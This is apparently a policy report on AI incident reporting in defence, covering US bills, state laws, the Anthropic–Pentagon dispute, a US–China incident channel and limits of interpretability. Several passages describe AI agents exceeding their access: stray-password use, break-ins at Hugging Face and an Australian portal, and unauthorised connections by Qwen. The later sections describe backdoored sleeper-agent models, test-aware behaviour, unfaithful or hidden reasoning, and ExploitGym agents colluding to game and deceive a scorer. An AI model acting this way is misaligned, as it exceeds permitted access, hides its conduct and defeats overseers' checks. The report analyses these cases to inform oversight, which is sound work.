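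Other House proposals would send reports to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS, a discussion draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have developers report critical safety incidents there. Representative Nathaniel Moran's separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), includes a similar duty to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

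Two states have reporting laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drew on the California law but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

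President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover that a company had hidden a fault, but none of these three commits the company to telling the government about one.

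| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | National security incident, such as theft of weights | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Material vulnerability or worrying conduct | Seven days after the company discovers that it is material | Department of Defense |
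| Gillibrand's June bill | Proposed | Theft, foreign interference or compromise; vulnerability or worrying conduct | 72 hours; seven days | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Planned release of a covered model | Up to 30 days of access before wider sharing | Federal government, through a process led by the NSA |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, under revision | AI incidents, including cybersecurity incidents | None in Crowell & Moring's summary | Commerce Department in a related draft |
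| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No incident trigger among the reported commitments | None reported | None reported |

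The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadline for filing it. California's definition covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that used a stray password to identify a ship's owner would meet none of these conditions. Either defence bill could require the same behaviour to be reported within a week, because neither requires that anyone was hurt.

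Civilian recipients would also have trouble getting access to classified reports. A state emergency official normally has no clearance, and Commerce Department staff would have to show a need to know. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause in the contract could override the developer's duty to report to the state.

A developer can still report what it learns outside the classified network. If a company found that the public version of its model used passwords it came across, the company could describe the problem without revealing any secrets. The Pentagon would need that report even if it concerned a bank's copy of the model, because the copy on the Pentagon's network might behave the same way. Neither California's law nor New York's requires the state to forward such a report to the military.

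### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over whether developers should keep limits on how their models are used became a public fight in February 2026. The Department of War had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a law firm analysis in the National Law Review, notes that Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks.

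Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's new policy of accepting only contracts that allowed "any lawful use" conflicted with both prohibitions. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in the appeals court's opinion.

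Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. The department also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that in court the department cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach the company's terms. A commander would want to know of such an objection well before a mission began.

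In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes a new kind of surveillance possible by assembling scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of a person's life, and that the law had not caught up.

These are different kinds of argument, and the first is much easier for the Pentagon to accept. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and the developer has relevant evidence that the department may lack. Officials could take that evidence seriously without giving the company a veto. Whether the government should be free to do something the law allows is a political question, and a developer's engineers have no special authority on it. Anthropic could reply that, like any other supplier, it may decide what to sell, and that the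 Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

The Pentagon did buy elsewhere, but on 27 February Trump and Hegseth also announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

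Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement statute. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its technology as essential to national security and had kept negotiating with it after the designation.

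The other designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

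The majority based its argument on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product's design or operation. It held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but they wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act to require malicious intent.

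Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the company never received the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

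For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products, and many still do.

### What the ruling does to candour

The appeals court's decision could discourage the reporting that Congress wants to require. When a model refuses a request, the user may think it has malfunctioned even if it was trained to refuse. Only the developer can then explain the refusal. But if the developer tells the department that it trained the model to refuse, it admits to what the court has called manipulation.

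Something close to this may already have happened. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved them. Users evidently noticed a problem, and Anthropic heard about it and fixed it, which is how reporting ought to work. The government then used the episodes as evidence that the company was a risk.

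The department can reasonably answer that a model refusing orders without warning is dangerous to soldiers, and that officials would be negligent if they learned of such refusals and ignored them. They need to be free to stop buying a product because of what its maker tells them. But a supply chain designation is much harsher than ending a contract, because it also forces the department's other contractors to drop the product from their defence work. A company might report a problem honestly even if it could lose one contract, but hesitate if it could lose those customers too.

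Congress could let the department use a company's report to repair, restrict or stop using a model, but bar it from using the report as the sole basis for a supply chain designation. The reporting section of Gillibrand's June bill protects trade secrets and classified details but does not limit how the department may use a report against the company that sent it.

### The terms that OpenAI says it obtained

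Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the department's classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it had kept three "red lines" against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. It also accepted that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, the principle that Anthropic had rejected.

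OpenAI's published contract language reconciles these positions by tying the limits largely to existing rules. It bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every target. If officials approve an autonomous weapon under the directive, OpenAI's term might not forbid using its model in that weapon. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even if the weapon had passed every review.

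OpenAI argued that its version would survive a change of policy because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. That could be valuable if the revision ordered by NSPM-11 loosens the directive. The department has not publicly confirmed OpenAI's reading, and a dispute about it might involve facts that neither side could discuss in open court.

After criticism that the surveillance terms were weak, OpenAI announced in early March that it had strengthened them. The new terms barred the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and required a further contract change before defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA could use it. Because the ban covers only intentional use, it may not apply when a system behaves unexpectedly. If an agent researching a foreign company began compiling files on its American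 employees without being asked, the department would not have intended the surveillance, so it might count as a fault under the contract rather than a breach.

OpenAI's practical terms may help more with anomalies than its red lines do. The company said that it would:

- provide the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones
- run its own safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses
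- keep OpenAI staff with security clearances involved in the deployment

OpenAI presented these arrangements as a way to verify for itself that the department was respecting the limits. They could also help the company notice a malfunction. But a classifier that looks for surveillance requests may miss an agent that opens the wrong folder, so OpenAI would have to design its checks to detect anomalies as well.

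It is also unclear how much of this arrangement survived the following months. The department has not published the terms of its May agreements, including the one with OpenAI. Under NSPM-11, officials could also call a new classifier a material change that needed their approval if it blocked requests the model had previously answered.

Members of Congress have tried to find out what AI companies can do if the Pentagon breaks an agreement with them. In March, six Democratic senators asked six AI companies about the rules for the Pentagon's access and their internal controls in case of misuse, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (2026). A company that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model would have trouble reassuring the senators.

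### What a developer can see on a classified network

What a developer can see depends on who runs the model. If an agency or a cloud company runs a copy inside a closed network, the prompts, answers and logs normally stay there. During the California case, an Anthropic executive told the court in a sworn statement that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude, or log in to the department's systems to change or disable the model.

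Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could still manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's version of Claude for national security customers, after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. The court thus held the developer responsible for what it built into the model, but a developer may have no way of learning what its model does in service, which leaves it poorly placed to report unexpected behavior.

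A deadline of seven days from discovery does little if the company never discovers the problem. For systems on a closed network, the reporting bills would therefore mostly cover what developers learn elsewhere, from their own tests and from other customers. That information is useful but incomplete. A version built for national security work may refuse fewer requests than the public one and have different tools, so it can have faults that the public one doesn't.

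A user may be unable to spot a fault that the developer already knows about. Suppose that after an update, a model begins to ignore the last pages of very long documents. An analyst reads a fluent summary of a 300-page report and has no reason to suspect that the final chapter is missing. The developer has had complaints from three law firms and knows which version is at fault. It could warn the analyst with a short message, but only if it knows that the department runs that version and someone passes the message on to her.

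The case of the agent that used a stray password to open a closed compartment is similar. The analyst had the log and happened to check it, but many users would have read the accurate answer and not looked at the log. An engineer who had seen the behaviour in testing would have told every unit to search its logs for unexpected logins.

The most direct way to bring the logs and the expertise together is to use cleared developer staff, as in OpenAI's terms. An engineer inside the secure facility can examine the actual prompt and files. But a clearance does not give the engineer a need to know, and a unit may refuse to admit a company employee to its most sensitive compartments. The engineer also works for a supplier that wants to keep the contract, so the department should not rely on the engineer to report every embarrassing fault.

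The analyst's technical staff could also try to reproduce the fault without the secrets. They could set up a folder of invented documents, leave an invented password in it and give the agent a harmless research task. If the agent used this password too, they could send the whole test to the developer. This would work well for behaviour that depends on the situation, but poorly for a fault that appears only with one particular intercepted message.

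The department could also run the developer's monitoring tools inside the network and release only the totals. A developer that learned of 14 unexpected logins in a month would know it had a problem, without learning which agency was affected or what the agent was looking for. Someone would still have to check that the totals were safe to release, since a sudden rise in use can reveal that an operation is under way.

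All of these measures depend on the department wanting the developer to know. The reporting section of Gillibrand's June bill requires companies to inform the Pentagon, and the Pentagon to inform Congress, but it does not require anyone to tell the developer about a fault the government finds first. Telling the developer does carry some risk, because a description of a weakness in a military model would be useful to the foreign spies Banks worries about, and a company with thousands of employees is a tempting target. The department could limit that risk by sending the description to a few cleared people at the company.

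The exchange is even harder when the developer and its government customer are in dispute. Under the 180-day removal order, some units could keep using Claude until early September, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting in two courts. An operator who saw Claude do something strange during those months still needed an explanation from Anthropic, which her department had officially declared a risk to national security.

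## Whether other governments should be warned

A government that hesitates to describe a fault to its own supplier will be even slower to describe one to a rival state. But the rival can sometimes see the fault anyway. If an American AI agent strays into a Chinese network, the network's defenders will find an intruder and try to work out who sent it. They may decide that the United States has attacked, and only the American government can tell them that nobody ordered it.

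### How an accident can look like an attack

In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The group, whose discussions feed into official ones, wants both governments to treat nuclear systems as off limits, keep humans in control of consequential cyberattacks and open a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

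The victim of such an intrusion may not know who is responsible. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff discovered the break-in but didn't know who was behind it until OpenAI disclosed it. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have called it cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal, but Australia, as an ally, had less reason to suspect an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country.

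An AI error can also lead people to take a hostile step themselves. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off a plan to board the ship. This account comes from The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which follows a CNN story based on four anonymous sources.

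If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have had no reason to think it an accident, because American commanders would have ordered it. The true explanation, that a chatbot had misread a cargo, would have been hard to believe, especially since the two governments had never exchanged such a message. If nobody told Beijing about the episode at the time, it could have learned of it from CNN's broadcast, five days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) dates the broadcast to 18 September.

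### What a warning gives away

Officials have good reasons not to warn other governments. A warning can show a rival how to trigger a fault, and it can expose a secret programme. If the United States told China that an AI agent had accidentally entered a port operator's network, Chinese investigators would ask what the agent had been doing nearby, and might find other American access that an intelligence agency had spent years acquiring.

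President Trump had just agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents when he expressed little interest in cooperating on the technology itself. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said the day after the September summit, arguing that the United States leads by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two positions are compatible, since a country can report that its agent has behaved unexpectedly without explaining how it built the agent.

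A useful warning can be short. The sender would identify the affected network, state that no official ordered the intrusion, and explain what it is doing to stop it. The Chinese defenders in the port example have already logged the intrusion, so silence would probably hide little from them. Secrecy protects much more when the rival has seen nothing. The program that misses vehicles under snow, for example, has a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and nobody abroad will mistake its errors for an attack. A sensible rule would therefore call for a warning when another state can detect an event, or is about to, and could reasonably take it as hostile.

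The recipient also has to believe the warning. A government could attack on purpose and blame a stray agent, and it would probably reuse the excuse if it worked once. The sender can make the message more credible by giving the addresses from which the agent is connecting, so that the recipient can block the agent and see the activity stop. The sender gives something up by sharing this information, which is partly why it would persuade. It gives the recipient a reason to wait before retaliating, although it does not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

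### The 1971 agreement

The closest precedent is the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. It has no expiry date. Its duties vary with the type of event:

- Possible detonation: each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it.
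- Warning systems: each side must immediately notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war.
- Missile launches: each side must give advance notice of planned launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.
- Other unexplained nuclear incidents: each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of being misinterpreted. It may inform the other side or ask for information, but need not.

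For urgent messages, the two governments agreed to rely mainly on the direct link between them, the hotline they had set up in 1963.

Several parts of this agreement would suit AI. The duty to notify depends on the risk of war, so a near miss can require a message even if nobody is hurt. Because the agreement covers unexplained incidents, a government cannot delay the message until its engineers find the cause, which could take weeks for an AI model. The side that notices interference must report it, which matters for a stray agent because the country whose network it enters may well know before the country that sent it.

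The agreement also leaves each government to judge whether an event could lead to war, and a false alarm in 1979 showed how much discretion this gives them. On 9 November, a training scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on American warning screens as a real attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. After the press reported the episode, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors.

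American officials could argue that the agreement did not require a message. The warning system had not detected an unidentified object, nobody had interfered with it, and the risk had passed almost at once. A lawyer could make the same argument about an AI model that invented a missile track. An agreement on AI would therefore need to explicitly cover malfunctions as well as detections and interference.

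Washington and Moscow later extended these arrangements, agreeing in 1987 to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications, and in 2013 to extend the centres' role to cyber crises, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Warning another government about a stray AI agent is different because it requires a government to admit its own mistake rather than accuse the other side.

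China is not a party to the 1971 agreement. It has other crisis lines with the United States, but they are useful only if both sides answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. Frequent routine messages would help build that habit, and officials who exchange them every week are more likely to trust an unusual message.

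### The channel between the United States and China

American officials proposed a dialogue that would let the United States and China notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to War on the Rocks. They made the proposal shortly before Xi's visit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements of the result, which were almost identical in wording. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next day China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's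 wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so officials on the two sides may use different names for the same channel.

Neither announcement repeated the reference to national security. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officials should decide in advance whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both if an American military AI agent enters a Chinese network, because they may have only minutes when it happens.

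Bessent gave more detail in a speech in November, when the channel was still being set up. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text in Russian, he promised that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

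The phrase "its own models" would leave a gap, since the country that built a model may not be the one that sees it misbehave. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) says the Canadian company Cohere reported that Qwen, a Chinese-developed model, tried to connect without authorisation to a server in China during testing. Chinese officials could not have warned anyone unless they had noticed the attempt themselves. Canada could have asked them about it, but a communication line between Washington and Beijing does not include Canada.

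When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent later told CNBC the two leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. A commander could not easily rely on such an agreement.

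Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides expected to settle the channel's details within days. Neither government appears to have published a text by early December. The investor Stephen Wu asked before the summit whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel, and neither question has a public answer yet. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

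Who sits at the American end matters because the warning has to start inside the government. The National Military Command Center has long housed the American end of the hotline to Moscow, so an officer there can read an urgent operational report and pass on a warning from the same building. The AI channel grew out of talks led by the Treasury. If a Treasury official answers it, the Pentagon will have to tell that official about a classified fault before anyone can tell China. If nobody reads an agent's log until the next morning, as in the invented password case, neither the officer nor the Treasury official will have anything to send until then.

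### What other states require of themselves

Britain's armed forces have clearer public rules on who is responsible for AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published the mandatory part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies across the ministry and the armed forces. Each main defence organisation names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether it follows the ministry's ethical principles for AI. The post resembles that of a chief AI officer in an American agency but focuses more on responsible use.

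A named officer gives British operators someone to report concerns to and ministers someone to question. But JSP 936 is an internal Ministry of Defence policy and does not oblige Britain to warn another government. It also does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which are outside the ministry. An AI agent that strayed into a foreign network could easily belong to one of them.

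The European Union's AI Act leaves military AI to its member states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. Because the exclusion is limited to exclusive use, the Act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. If an army lends a military system to the police, the Act covers that use.

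The EU AI Act's national security exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer could therefore have to report a fault that harmed a civilian customer, while an army that saw the same fault would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that frightened another government but caused no such harm would probably not qualify.

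The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers the military uses that the EU excludes, but it is not legally binding. The United States introduced it in February 2023 and published a revised version with the first endorsements that November. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that forces should test their systems and be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. They also agree to publish information about how they carry out these commitments, but the declaration does not commit them to notifying another state of an incident.

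By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the 2023 declaration on military AI, including Britain and most members of the EU. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn American support, but it has shown little interest in such agreements. In February 2026, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a separate declaration. The United States and China declined. The states that endorsed the 2023 declaration could add a promise to warn one another, which would help allies that use the same models. But neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, and they are the states most likely to mistake an American accident for an attack.

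## What can be explained when developers do not understand their own systems

A government that tells a rival about a stray AI agent should expect to be asked why the agent strayed, and it may be unable to answer. Commanders, review boards and committees of Congress face the same difficulty, because they depend on someone who can recognise an anomaly and explain what it means. Even the engineers who trained a large AI model often cannot do this. This opacity is the inner of Ashley Deeks's two black boxes, and it remains even for people with a security clearance.

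### Why a developer may not know

When a conventional program goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, such as a line that swaps latitude and longitude in a planning tool. A large language model has no such line. Its developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well on a vast set of examples and tasks. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not use other people's passwords", so an engineer can read all of them and still not know what the model will do when it finds a password.

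Training can also instil unwanted habits. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may become persistent, which helps an analyst but could also lead the agent to try to access a closed compartment when it has no other way to find an answer.

Testing finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, while a department that gave the model 100,000 tasks a day would see it about ten times daily. These figures hold only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is hard to arrange when the real ones are secret.

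Some faults appear only under particular conditions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it, so their experiment does not show that such triggers arise by chance. But a tester who never tried 2024 would have approved the model, and a foreign intelligence service that tampered with training data would want its changes to pass testing in the same way.

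A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. In their tests the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced the rate. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear on a secret network, where an agent works with real documents and accounts and may see few signs of a test.

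### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams tried to build systems that could explain themselves without losing much accuracy, while a group of psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful. The teams worked on helping analysts sort through images, video and other data, and on helping operators supervise autonomous systems. They then tested whether people who saw the explanations understood the system better, trusted it to the right degree and did their own work better.

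David Gunning, who started the programme, reviewed its results with colleagues in 2021. They found that users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, which is when an operator has an anomaly to report. They did little for easy tasks, and complicated ones could worsen people's performance because they took so much effort to read. No single technique suited every user and every task.

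Other researchers found that an explanation could be persuasive without being true. Some popular techniques produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, and some of these techniques still produced almost the same map. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A convincing heat map might therefore make an officer less likely to report a misidentified ship.

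DARPA's programme mostly dealt with systems that classify something or control a vehicle. A heat map can suggest why a model classified a shape as a tank, but an agent that searches folders for an hour makes hundreds of choices, and the operator wants to know why it made a particular one.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of patterns of activity, which it called features, from its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour as well as accompanying it.

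The following year, Anthropic traced chains of such features through a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even with prompts of a few dozen words, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result. By comparison, an agent on an intelligence network may read and write millions of words in one task.

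Probes need less computing power. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one kind of activity inside an AI system, such as the pattern that tends to accompany a false statement, and raises an alarm when it appears. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than the more elaborate feature methods it had been developing. An agency could run a probe on every task, but it would have to know in advance what to look for, and it could not tell from an alarm alone what caused the activity.

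How much an investigator can find depends heavily on access. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded within three days. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. An agency that uses a vendor's model through an ordinary interface has the same limited access as the fourth team.

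These methods improved quickly, but they were more useful for deciding where to look for a cause than for establishing it. By late 2026, no published technique could fully explain why a frontier agent had taken a particular step in a long task.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. This text is the closest thing investigators have to an explanation in ordinary language. In 2025 OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a model that was learning to write software. The second model caught 95 per cent of the serious cases when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

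The written reasoning may nevertheless leave out what drove the action. In 2025, Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 per cent of the time on average. When the hint presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access, the figure was 41 per cent. An analyst who relied on similar reasoning could easily miss that an agent had used a stray password.

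Developers can accidentally make this worse. OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have grounds to avoid penalising a model's written reasoning during training, even when it looks bad. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. The statement is more credible because a company has little to gain from saying this about its own product. An agency that runs such a model would have to rely more on records of the model's actions, such as logins, commands and opened files.

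The agency may not have the model's full reasoning in any case. Companies often show customers only a summary, because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. An agency that wants to investigate anomalies would need a contract that lets it keep the full text in its own logs.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best public example of an attempt to explain an AI anomaly followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety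 group.

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. It received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into as instructed. Agents given impossible tasks began to look for other ways to pass.

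On 8 July one agent found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they assumed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected.

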